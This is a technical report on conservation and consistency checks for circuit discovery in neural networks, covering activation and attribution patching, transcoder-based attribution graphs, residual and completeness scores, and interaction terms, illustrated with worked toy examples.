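# Conservation and Consistency Checks for Circuit Discovery in Neural Networks

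## Circuits, attribution graphs and what a check compares

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour through its internal parts. A circuit is a subset of those parts, with the connections between them, that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Circuit discovery is the search for such subsets, and software now does much of it. In a standard example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper traced this behaviour, which it calls indirect object identification, to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

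A discovery method returns an answer whether or not the model works that way, so researchers need to test the answer. The easiest tests use arithmetic to compare two quantities that should agree. If a method assigns each part of the network a contribution to the output, researchers can check whether the contributions add up to the output. If it predicts that switching off a part will lower the output by 2, they can switch that part off and measure the change. The difficulty is knowing how closely the quantities should agree and how strongly a match supports the method's answer.

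### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding. It then keeps one running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an output y from the stream's current value x and adds it back, leaving x + y in the stream.

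Two kinds of layer do this. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which moves information between token positions. A head first computes an attention pattern, a set of weights over the current and earlier positions. It then takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, applies a linear transformation, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time and passes its input through a bank of neurons, which are simple nonlinear units. Before each layer, the model normalises the stream, which involves dividing by a measure of its size. At the end, a matrix turns the final vector into logits, one number for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means that token is more likely to come next.

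We can draw this computation as a graph with a node for each component and an edge wherever one component's output enters another's input. A component is any internal unit that a researcher can score or intervene on, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or one of the learned features described below. The graph is dense because whatever a component adds to the stream is available to every later layer. Since components add their outputs to the stream, there is reason to expect their contributions to sum to a definite total, but they often don't because of the nonlinear steps in between (attention patterns, neurons, normalisation).

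Most experiments reduce the output to a single number, the metric. For the Mary and John sentences, it is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences.

### Patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation, the value it computes on one input, with its value on another input and measures the change in the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*) illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations. Then she runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites the output of one MLP layer with the saved Louvre value, and checks whether "Rome" has become less likely relative to "Paris". She repeats this for every component of interest. The choice of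 prompts determines what she can find. Both are English statements about where a landmark is, so patching a component that registers only the language will have no effect.

By convention, the prompt that produces the behaviour is called the clean input and the contrasting prompt is called the corrupted input. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run and shows which components the behaviour needs. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run and shows which components are enough to restore it. If the Colosseum prompt is the clean one, the experiment above is noising. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric, and the same component can look important in one and unimportant in the other.

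The natural comparison for any patching result is the total effect, the change in the metric when the whole input changes from corrupted to clean. (In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) use the term for the effect of one feature through all its pathways.) Patching must reproduce the total effect exactly when it covers what Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call a complete cut, meaning either every position of one layer or the last vector before the logits. Everything downstream depends on the prompt only through those activations, so patching all of them is the same as switching the prompt. For a whole layer, the two prompts must have the same length and line up token by token. If the patch covers less than a complete cut, the equality is no longer guaranteed. In their example, a film review whose two versions differ in two words, patching only one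 of those words at layer 2 has roughly half the effect of patching every position.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the total effect splits exactly into an effect through one component alone, an effect through everything that bypasses it, and an interaction term. The interaction term is the part of the effect that depends on two or more components or routes changing together. Because of this term, the first two effects may not sum to the total.

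Path patching lets a component's new activation reach only a chosen target, whereas an ordinary patch affects everything downstream. Wang and colleagues began their search by patching each head's direct path to the logits, which passes through no other head, using activations from a sentence with three unrelated names. A few heads in the late layers stood out. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer number comes first) caused a large drop in the metric, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so those two heads had been reducing the model's preference for the right answer.

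All this is slow, since every patch needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching is a gradient-based estimate of the same effects. It multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient of the metric, that is, by the rate at which the metric changes as the activation changes:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient of the metric at the clean activation

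According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), attribution patching can score every component at once with two forward passes and one backward pass. Its estimates are first-order, meaning they treat the metric as linear in the activations. Suppose the metric is the square of an activation, and patching changes that activation from 3 to 2. The true change in the metric is 4 − 9 = −5. The gradient at 3 is 6, so attribution patching estimates 6 × (−1) = −6.

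Edge attribution patching applies the idea to connections. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes two refinements. One, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. The other, relevance patching, replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves attribution from one layer to the next. Since relevance patching conserves attribution by definition, passing a check for that conservation is not evidence that the method works well.

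### Transcoders, local replacement models and attribution graphs

Heads and MLP layers are coarse units, and single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is an attempt to get finer and more readable ones. It is a wide, sparsely active network trained to imitate an MLP layer. Given the MLP's input h, it computes a long list of feature activations z, nearly all of them zero, and from these an imitation of the MLP's output:

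z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), imitated output = W_dec z + b_dec

The W's are matrices and the b's constants, all learned in training. The function f is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. For example, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes three features active on the word "Digital" in a prompt about an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. The paper uses cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

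The imitation is never perfect, and the error is sizable. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their new design still leaves an average of 27% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained across layers.

To study the original model despite this, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, a version of the original rewritten for one prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to diffusion models, describes three substitutions. The local replacement model fixes the divisor in each normalisation at its value on this prompt, fixes the attention patterns in the same way, and replaces each MLP with a transcoder plus an error term that restores the MLP's exact output. For example, if one coordinate of an MLP's output is 5.0 and the transcoder produces 4.6, the error term adds 0.4. The transcoder's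 error would be different on another prompt, so the 0.4 would be wrong there and the local replacement model is valid only for the prompt it was built on.

With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinear steps left are those inside the features, so each feature's input is a weighted sum of what came before. The local replacement model can therefore be drawn as an attribution graph, in which edges are the direct linear contributions of one node to another. The nodes are token embeddings, active features, output logits, and error nodes. An error node holds what the transcoder failed to reconstruct at one layer and position, and it has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The weight of an edge is the source's activation times a fixed connection strength, so a feature with activation 3 and connection strength −0.5 contributes −1.5. A positive edge raises the target's input, and a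 negative edge lowers it. On "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, Ameisen and colleagues found basketball features with positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit.

When the attention patterns are frozen, an attribution graph doesn't show why the model attended where it did. Every sum in the graph can be correct even when this is the interesting step. For example, if a text has mentioned Aunt Sally and breaks off at a later "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic model in the study, predicts "Sally" by attending back to the earlier mention. The graph shows edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why the model attended there.

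### Three kinds of output

What these methods hand back differs, and so does what one can check.

Attribution patching and one-at-a-time activation patching give each component or edge a score. If the scores are signed, it makes sense to add them and compare the sum with the total effect, but often they are unsigned. *Beyond Patching* (2026), for example, describes edge attribution patching as scoring each unit by the sum of its edges' absolute scores. These scores are fine for ranking, but opposing contributions no longer cancel when the scores are added, so the sum need not match the total effect.

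Other methods select a subgraph, the set of components and connections that make up the circuit. The 26 heads of Wang and colleagues are an example. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists some automatic ways to find a subgraph, such as removing edges step by step when patching them has little effect, or learning a mask over the edges by optimisation. A researcher can also keep the top entries of a ranking. A selection alone contains no quantities to add up, so the only way to check it is to run the circuit. This means ablating everything outside the circuit (replacing it with zeros, average values or values from other inputs) and measuring how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, which is called its faithfulness.

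An attribution graph has signed weights on its edges and applies to a single prompt. Its claims are the most detailed, so they can be checked in the most ways, but only before the graph is pruned. These graphs can have millions of edges, so researchers prune them before reading them. Ameisen and colleagues typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. A pruned graph is effectively a selected subgraph with weights, and the weights entering a node may no longer add up because some have been removed.

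### The checks

The table below labels each comparison as exact, approximate or passing by construction. An exact comparison tests an identity that holds mathematically for the original model under stated conditions, so a mismatch means there is a bug or one of the conditions doesn't hold. An approximate comparison normally shows some gap, and the size of the gap is the finding. A comparison passes by construction when the method's own definitions guarantee the match. A failure still reveals a programming error, but a pass is no evidence about the original model.

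The last sort is easy to mistake for a result. The replacement score, for example, measures how much of an attribution graph runs through features rather than error nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds such graphs from the model's own neurons, and the score is 1.0 when all the neurons are included. This is because a full set of neurons leaves no reconstruction error, so the score is no sign that anyone understands the graph. Ameisen and colleagues similarly acknowledge that in their own intervention experiments, with attention frozen, direct links between features are "nearly forced to be confirmed".

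| Check | The two things compared | Output it applies to | Kind of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node sum | A node's value before its nonlinearity; the sum of its incoming edges and constants | Unpruned attribution graph | By construction |
| Same output | The local replacement model's output; the original model's output on the same prompt | Attribution graph | By construction |
| Sum to total | The sum of all scores; the total effect | Signed scores | Exact for integrated gradients on the inputs, given enough steps; approximate for a single gradient; no identity for components patched one at a time |
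| Complete cut | The effect of patching a whole layer; the total effect | Patching scores (tests the procedure behind them) | Exact for aligned prompts |
| Effect split | The effect through a component, plus the effect of what bypasses it, plus the interaction term; the total effect | Patching scores | Exact with the interaction term, approximate without it |
| Gradient against patching | The attribution patching estimate; the measured patching effect | Scores | Approximate |
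| Prediction against intervention | The effect that the graph predicts; the effect measured in the original model | Attribution graph | Approximate for indirect effects; nearly by construction for direct edges under frozen attention |
| Faithfulness | The circuit's behaviour with the rest ablated; the full model's behaviour | Selected subgraph | Approximate; trivially exact if the circuit is the whole model |
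| Equivalent rewriting | The result before a reparameterization; the result after it | All three | Exact for the model's output; for the method's result, exact only if the method ignores how the weights are written |
| Repetition | The result of one analysis; the result with other prompts or another random seed | All three | Approximate |

The conservation residual is the difference between a node's value and the sum of its recorded contributions and constants. It is usually given as a relative error, so a node with value 2.0 whose contributions and constants sum to 1.9 has a residual of 5%. A reparameterization changes a model's weights without changing its input-output function. An example is doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights.

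### Three meanings of "completeness"

In this literature, "completeness" refers to three unrelated properties, so a sentence such as "the circuit has high completeness" is ambiguous unless the reader knows which one is meant.

In the attribution literature, completeness means that scores add up to the change in output. This usage comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients and which circuit papers such as *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) still cite. This report calls it the sum-to-total property.

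Wang and colleagues use "completeness" differently, to mean that the circuit contains all the nodes the model uses for the task. This property is called "coverage" below. A faithful circuit can lack it, for instance by leaving out backup heads that only start to matter when other heads stop working.

Ameisen and colleagues use "completeness" for a score on an attribution graph, which they pair with a replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues describe how to calculate both. The absolute values of all edge weights are first rescaled so that the edges entering each node sum to 1. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens along paths without error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

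The replacement score and the completeness score can differ substantially. Suppose the output gets 0.9 of its input from one feature and 0.1 from an error node, and that feature gets half its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while the completeness score is (1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.9), or about 0.71. The completeness score is also higher in practice. Across the four transcoder designs that Zhuo and colleagues compared, it ranged from 0.889 to 0.902, and the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617. Neither score measures whether contributions add up, since both discard the signs. Below, "completeness score" is always written in full. The complete cut of Tanyel and Ayvaz is unrelated to all three.

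### A toy network

Most of the checks are easier to follow on a network small enough to work out by hand. Its input is a single number x, and it computes

a = x, b = 2x, h = a + b − 2, y = ReLU(h).

The components a and b each take the input directly, and h adds them and subtracts a constant. y is both the output and the metric. The clean input x = 1 gives a = 1, b = 2 and y = 1. The corrupted input x = 0 gives y = 0.

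## Checking that contributions to a node add up

In the toy network at x = 1, the node h receives 1 from a and 2 from b, and its constant is −2. These add up to the node's value, since 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. An unpruned attribution graph implies a sum like this for every feature, though a feature may have thousands of incoming edges.

The sum gives the feature's pre-activation, the input to its nonlinearity, not its activation, the output. At x = 0.5, the toy's contributions are 0.5 and 1, so h = 0.5 + 1 − 2 = −0.5. But y = 0, so the sum no longer equals y. *DifFRACT* therefore decomposes pre-activations, which also makes it possible to study what keeps an inactive feature off.

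### Where the identity comes from

Suppose a feature t reads the residual stream at some layer and token position. Its pre-activation is

h_t = e · norm(r) + b_enc

where r is the stream's vector at that point, e is the feature's row of the encoder matrix, and b_enc is its bias. Expanding r turns this into a list of contributions, provided that every step of the expansion is linear.

In the local replacement model, every step is. With the divisor fixed, normalisation is linear (it typically also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which is linear anyway), and with the attention patterns fixed, so is each attention head. The vector r is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP layers, and each MLP's output equals

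z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec + ε

where the z's are feature activations, each d is the vector that a feature adds to the stream, b_dec is the decoder bias and ε is the transcoder's error. Fixing the set of active features keeps this list short, since a feature with z = 0 contributes nothing.

Substituting these pieces into the formula for h_t gives

h_t = Σ z (d · g) + Σ (ε · g) + Σ (m · g) + constant

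The first sum runs over active earlier features, the second over error nodes, and the third over the token embeddings m. The vector g is the gradient of h_t with respect to the stream at the place where the source writes. Once the patterns and divisors are fixed, g doesn't depend on any activation. Each term is then the weight of one incoming edge, and the equation is exact. A single backward pass from t yields g at every layer and position, and so all of t's incoming edges. (A feature of a cross-layer transcoder writes to several layers, so its edge adds up one term for each.)

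That backward pass has to stop at the outputs of the MLPs, or it will count some effects twice. Suppose a feature is z = ReLU(a) and a node is h = a + z. At a = 1 the node's value is 2, and the edges from a and z contribute 1 each. If the gradient also flowed back through z, a's contribution would be 2, and adding z's 1 would bring the total to 3. If the gradient stops at z, a's indirect effect appears only once, as an edge from a to z.

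*ADAG* (2026) gets a similar identity without transcoders. It builds its graphs from the model's own neurons and uses relevance patching, which does not change the model's output on the given input.

### Biases and error nodes

The constant includes everything that doesn't come from an active feature, an error node or an embedding. *DifFRACT* calls it the effective bias. It consists of the target's own encoder bias, the decoder biases of earlier transcoders, the biases inside attention layers, the shifts that follow normalisation, and a small correction for rounding in attention. A bias from an earlier layer reaches the target by the same routes as a feature's output, so it also needs multiplying by g. Because g depends on the attention patterns, the constant varies from prompt to prompt and can't be computed from the weights alone.

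Where to count the biases is partly a bookkeeping choice. Moving the decoder biases into the error nodes would leave the total the same, but *DifFRACT* keeps them separate so that an error node holds only what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Ameisen and colleagues write the identity without a constant, and their transcoder formula has no bias terms either. For circuit-tracer, Hanna and colleagues list features, error nodes and input tokens as the sources of edges, with no node for biases. Summing the edges of an existing graph therefore requires knowing how it handles biases. In the toy example, leaving out the −2 gives a sum of 3 instead of 1.

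The error nodes add back the difference between the true value and the transcoder's output. Suppose a transcoder stands in for b and outputs 1.7 where the true value is 2. Without an error node, the sum would be 1 + 1.7 − 2 = 0.7. The error node adds the missing 0.3, so the sum is 1. Even with a useless transcoder that always outputs 0, the error node would hold 2 and the sum would still be 1 + 0 + 2 − 2 = 1. The identity holds however bad the transcoder is, so passing the check gives no information about the original model.

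The correction can be large. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with their biggest cross-layer transcoder, without error terms, and the result predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. (They had picked prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so these weren't the easiest ones.)

### How to run the check

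A guaranteed identity is still worth checking, because the software may implement it wrongly and because nobody reads the full graph. Researchers discard, merge and prune edges first, and each of these steps can change the sum. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Confirm that the local replacement model reproduces the original output on the prompt.
2. Pick a target feature, take its pre-activation from a forward pass, and compute the constant separately. Then add up all the incoming edges, with no cutoff. Any gap beyond rounding error points to a bug.
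3. Recompute the gap after each step that shrinks the graph, and record its absolute size as well as the relative one.
4. Repeat a few targets in higher numerical precision.
5. Where the relative gap is large, look at the denominator before blaming the graph.

Comparing the local replacement model with the original can show a small mismatch even when nothing is wrong. *DifFRACT* studies FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that turns noise into a picture in four denoising steps. Over 512 prompts, the paper substituted the local replacement model at one step and compared the final image representations with the originals. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.985 for substitution at the first step and 1.0000 at the last. *DifFRACT* attributes the difference to rounding errors, which the later steps amplify.

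For the relative gap, *DifFRACT* uses

residual = |sum of edges − (h_t − constant)| / |h_t − constant|

The formula above divides by the part of the pre-activation that the edges have to explain, which is h minus its constant. One could also divide by h itself, so a percentage is hard to interpret without its formula. In the toy example, h is 1 and h minus its constant is 3. If the edges leave 0.3 unexplained, the residual is 10% by that formula and 30% as a share of h.

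### What discarding, merging and pruning do to the sum

*DifFRACT* applies a typical series of reductions, first discarding edges with an absolute weight below 0.001 and edges from barely active features. This breaks the identity slightly, because many tiny contributions can add up to a noticeable amount.

Computing the inputs of every feature would take too many backward passes, so the method stops after 1,000, which takes about 40 minutes per graph on one high-end GPU. This leaves some features with known outputs but unknown inputs. The method adds their contributions together in "truncation-error" nodes, grouped by layer and position. This preserves the sum, except that the method drops any group whose total is below 0.001.

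The method then merges each feature's nodes across positions by adding their edge weights, so a feature that is active at 50 positions has one node instead of 50. Merging only regroups the terms, so it preserves the sum exactly. It reduces the median image graph from 10,356 nodes to 900.

Merging can hide cancellation. If a feature contributes +5 at one position and −4.8 at another, the merged edge has a weight of 0.2 and the feature looks unimportant. The conservation residual can't reveal this because merging doesn't change the total. If pruning follows, it may remove the feature altogether, since it ranks the merged weights. *DifFRACT* builds the graph before merging, so that such features at least get into it, and keeps a map of the positions where each one is active. The map doesn't record whether the feature's contribution at each position was positive or negative. One can detect cancellation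 by comparing the merged weight with the sum of the absolute contributions before merging, which are 0.2 and 9.8 in this example.

Some methods merge token positions before building a graph. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages a model's activations over a whole turn of a conversation and learns features of the average. Its graphs have nodes for each turn instead of each token, which keeps graphs of long conversations readable but leaves no contributions from single positions to inspect. The learned features leave an error of 0.097 on the averages and 1.799 on individual tokens, on a scale where predicting all zeros would score 1.

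Pruning is the only one of these steps that removes substantial contributions on purpose. *DifFRACT* keeps the features and inputs that carry 80% of the influence on the target within each stream, then the edges that carry 98% of what remains. It never prunes error nodes, because if it did, a growing residual could mean that the graph had lost either real structure or transcoder error.

### How large the residuals are

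*DifFRACT* measured the residual for 86 target features in FLUX.1[schnell], which has separate residual streams for the text prompt and the image. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one denoising step, and the residual covers only that target node. The figures before pruning already include the effect of discarding small edges.

| Residual | Image targets (51) | Text targets (35) |
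|---|---|---|
| Before pruning, mean | 7.86% | 5.14% |
| Before pruning, median | 6.49% | 4.17% |
| Before pruning, range | 0.43% to 28.79% | under 0.1% to 29.74% |
| After pruning, mean | 12.38% | 9.13% |
| After pruning, median | 10.87% | 8.29% |
| After pruning, range | 1.15% to 30.55% | under 0.1% to 29.10% |

With exact arithmetic and no cutoff, the residual before pruning would be zero. *DifFRACT* attributes nearly all of it to the cutoff. Rounding could also contribute, since the image model runs in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Re-tracing four targets in 32-bit precision changed the residual by at most 0.35 percentage points, so rounding seems to matter little, though four targets is a small sample. A more direct test of the cutoff's effect would be to lower it and see whether the residual shrinks towards zero.

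Image targets do worse mainly because they lose more in absolute terms, with a median gap of 3.10 compared with 1.25 for text targets. The median denominators are closer, at 50.5 and 41.7. An edge in a merged image graph combines about five positions on average, compared with three in a text graph, so image graphs have more small pieces that can fall below the cutoff.

The denominator matters much more when comparing models. *DifFRACT* also traced 80 graphs in each of two other image generators. On FLUX.1[dev], the median residual before pruning was 20.3%, about three times that of the image targets above. The absolute gap was a little smaller (2.55), but the median denominator was only 11.8. On SD3.5-medium, the median residual was 42.6% and the mean was 60.6%. The denominator was below 2 in 45 of the 80 graphs, so even a gap of less than one unit produced a large percentage residual.

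Tiny denominators are only part of the explanation, since the other 35 graphs still had a median residual of 26.5%. SD3.5-medium's features are about ten times weaker than those of the FLUX models, but the cutoff stayed at 0.001, so the cutoff probably removed a larger share of SD3.5-medium's contributions. These percentages are a poor way to rank the three models, which differ much less in *DifFRACT*'s ablation test (covered in a later section).

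### A small residual can hide large errors

Error nodes count towards the sum, so a graph can have a small residual and still explain little. *DifFRACT* therefore also reports how much of the target's value, after subtracting the constant, comes from each kind of source in the pruned graph. These are averages over the same 86 targets:

| Source | Image targets | Text targets | All |
|---|---|---|---|
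| Features | 46.1% | 84.1% | 61.6% |
| Error nodes | 30.1% | 3.5% | 19.3% |
| Input embeddings | 11.9% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Lost to cutoffs | 7.5% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Lost to pruning | 4.4% | 5.8% | 5.0% |

For image targets, the 7.86% residual makes the graphs look far more informative than they are, because nearly a third of the value comes from error nodes. *DifFRACT* advises reading such a graph as an account of roughly half the target's value. The error nodes in this table include both truncation errors and the transcoder's own errors. Separating the two helps when diagnosing a graph, because more backward passes can reduce a large truncation error, while a large transcoder error requires a better transcoder.

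The shares are signed, so features with a combined share of 84% might be contributing +150% and −66%. The signs also show whether the sum overshoots or falls short, which the residuals can't. For text targets, the average signed loss to cutoffs is only 0.7%, although the average residual before pruning is 5.14%. The sum must therefore overshoot for some targets and fall short for others, so the losses cancel in the average. For image targets, the two figures are nearly equal (7.5% and 7.86%), so the sum almost always falls short.

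Pruning can also lower the residual, because contributions can be positive or negative. Suppose the edges should add up to 10, but the cutoff has removed small positive contributions worth 0.5, which leaves 9.5 and a residual of 5%. If pruning now removes an edge of −0.4, the sum rises to 9.9 and the residual falls to 1%, even though the graph has lost another real contribution. In practice, the largest residual among the text targets fell from 29.74% to 29.10% after pruning, so the residual fell for at least one target, and on SD3.5-medium the median fell from 42.6% to 41.1%. *DifFRACT* calls such reductions an artefact of the metric. Reporting the total absolute weight of the removed edges next to the residual would expose them.

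### Influence, completeness and replacement scores

Unlike the residual, the completeness and replacement scores of Ameisen and colleagues separate features from error nodes. Both start from the influence matrix. If A(t, s) is the weight of the edge from s to t after the rescaling described earlier (absolute values, with the edges into each node summing to 1), the influence matrix is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

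where I is the identity matrix. The entries of A² add up all two-step paths between two nodes, counting each path as the product of its edge weights, and A³ does the same for three-step paths. B(t, s) is thus the combined strength of all paths from s to t. The series comes to an end because edges only run forwards. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output logit's row of B. If the graph has several output logits, the influence is an average weighted by their probabilities.

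Every path traced back from the output ends at a token or an error node, since only these have no inputs. In an unpruned graph their influences on the output therefore sum to 1, and

replacement score = sum of B(output, s) over all tokens s

completeness score = Σ w(t) × (1 − error share of t) / Σ w(t)

Here w(t) is the influence of node t, with the output's influence set to 1, and the error share is the part of t's rescaled input that comes from error nodes. In the earlier small example, the replacement score was 0.45, and the two error nodes have influences of 0.1 and 0.45, which add up to the remaining 0.55.

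The rescaling discards the information that a conservation check uses. If a bug deletes the edge from b in the toy network, the sum becomes 1 − 2 = −1 instead of 1, and the residual is 2/3, or 67%. If we treat a as an input token and h as the output, both scores are still a perfect 1.0, because there are no error nodes and rescaling gives the only remaining edge, from a, a weight of 1. With the useless transcoder that outputs 0 in place of b, the sum is exact, but both scores are only 0.33 because the error node supplies two of the three units of input.

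Taking absolute values also changes what counts as a large error. If a node receives +5 from a feature and −4 from an error node, the feature's rescaled share is 5/9, or 0.56. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative, which would make the feature's share 1.0. A published score is ambiguous unless the paper says which option it used.

### Reported scores

For their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues compare a cross-layer transcoder with a set of per-layer transcoders, each of which imitates one MLP. Both have 10 million features in total. The paper illustrates the difference with a pair of graphs for a single prompt whose next word is "telephone". The completeness scores are 0.80 for the cross-layer version and 0.78 for the per-layer one, and the replacement scores are 0.61 and 0.37. Across an evaluation set of 260 prompts, moving from per-layer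 to cross-layer transcoders brought the biggest improvement of any change of method, and adding features helped with diminishing returns.

Path length probably explains why the two graphs have similar completeness scores but very different replacement scores. Each step along a path loses some influence to error nodes, and paths in per-layer graphs have more steps. For a different prompt, about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues report average path lengths of 2.3 for the cross-layer graph and 3.7 for the per-layer one. Keeping 80% of the influence at each step would leave about 60% after 2.3 steps, and keeping 78% would leave about 40% after 3.7 steps. These results are close to the reported replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37, although the calculation mixes two prompts and assumes every path has the average length. A low replacement score may therefore reflect long chains of features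 more than unusually bad reconstruction at any one node.

Both scores also apply to pruned graphs if the removed nodes count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues give an example for a prompt where the model completes the acronym of an invented "International Advanced Security Group". The pruning threshold is roughly the share of influence on the output that pruning keeps.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
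|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

This result again comes from a single prompt, but it fits the paper's general estimate that pruning can remove about nine nodes in ten while lowering completeness by only 20%. These scores have an advantage over the conservation residual for judging how much is lost in pruning. They ignore signs and count whatever pruning removes as error, so removing a negative edge can't improve them. However, they don't include contributions that a cutoff discarded before scoring.

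The same names can also refer to a stricter calculation. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes the versions used on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring attribution graphs, where researchers select features and sort them into labelled groups. These versions count only influence from the grouped features. A score may be low simply because the researcher grouped few features, so it isn't comparable with the score of an unpruned graph.

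## Checking whether separate effects add up to the total effect

The contributions in an attribution graph add up because the local replacement model keeps every step between features linear. Patching uses the original model, where separate effects are not guaranteed to add up. If a researcher patches components one at a time, the sum of their effects can be well above or below the total effect, even if every measurement is correct.

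In the toy network, for example, the total effect is 1, since y is 1 on the clean input (a = 1, b = 2) and 0 on the corrupted one (a = 0, b = 0). Denoising a gives h = 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, and denoising b gives h = 0 + 2 − 2 = 0. In both cases y stays at 0, so each effect is 0 and the sum is 0. Noising a gives h = 0, and noising b gives h = −1. In both cases y drops from 1 to 0, so each effect is 1 and the sum is 2.

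The output here needs both a and b, as in an AND gate, so restoring only one has no effect, while removing either one eliminates the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical example of the same pattern. A drug activates a protein, and the two then act on the disease together. The drug cures people, but its direct effect and its indirect effect through the protein are both zero because neither the drug nor the protein works alone.

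An OR gate gives the reverse result. Suppose the output is y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), which rises to 1 and stays there. Either a or b alone is enough to make y = 1, so the denoising effects are 1 + 1, the noising effects are 0 + 0, and the total effect is 1. Both directions agree with the total only if we remove the nonlinearity, so that y = h (1 + 2 = 3).

### The interaction term

Take one component M and call everything that bypasses it "the rest". Write Y(1, 1) for the metric when M and the rest are both clean, Y(0, 0) when both are corrupted, Y(1, 0) when only M is clean (denoising M), and Y(0, 1) when only the rest is clean (noising M). Then

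pure indirect effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

pure direct effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

interaction term = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

and the three add up to the total effect, Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). For component a of the toy they are 0, 0 and 1. In the OR version they are 1, 1 and −1. The interaction formula comes from epidemiology, where it forms part of the four-way split of an effect that *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out.

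Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues show what this means for patching. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect. Noising measures Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1), which equals the pure indirect effect plus the whole interaction term. The gap between a component's two patching effects is therefore its interaction with the rest of the model. (Their name for the noising effect is the "natural indirect effect", a term that Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, had given to the denoising one.)

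Pearl also proved that the total effect always equals the effect of denoising M plus the effect of noising the rest, with no interaction term. In the toy example, denoising a has an effect of 0 and noising b has an effect of 1, which add up to the total effect of 1. The effects add up because the second change starts where the first one ended. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* extends the idea to several routes. If we switch the routes from corrupted to clean one after another, the successive changes add up to the total effect, but effects all measured from the corrupted run generally don't. The paper criticises earlier work for reporting each route's effect as a share of the sum of separate effects. Those shares always add up to 100%, even when the sum is far from the total effect.

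The identity with the interaction term has a similar weakness, because it holds for any four numbers, including those from a faulty patching script. Testing the script requires patching a complete cut and comparing the result with the effect of switching the prompt. The interaction term is still worth computing for its size and sign. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) makes the same case in medicine, where researchers often treat the term as a nuisance.

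### When the interaction is small

Suppose that switching from the corrupted to the clean prompt changes M's output by the vector δ_M and the output of its bypass by δ_B. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

interaction term = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

|interaction term| ≤ |δ_M| × |δ_B| × (largest curvature)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the residual stream. H is an average over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs, and the largest curvature is the maximum over the same region. As an example, let the stream be a single number z, starting at 0, and let the metric be z². If M adds 1 and the bypass adds 2, the four values of the metric are 0, 1, 4 and 9. The interaction is 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4, which matches 1 × 2 × 2, since the second derivative of z² is 2.

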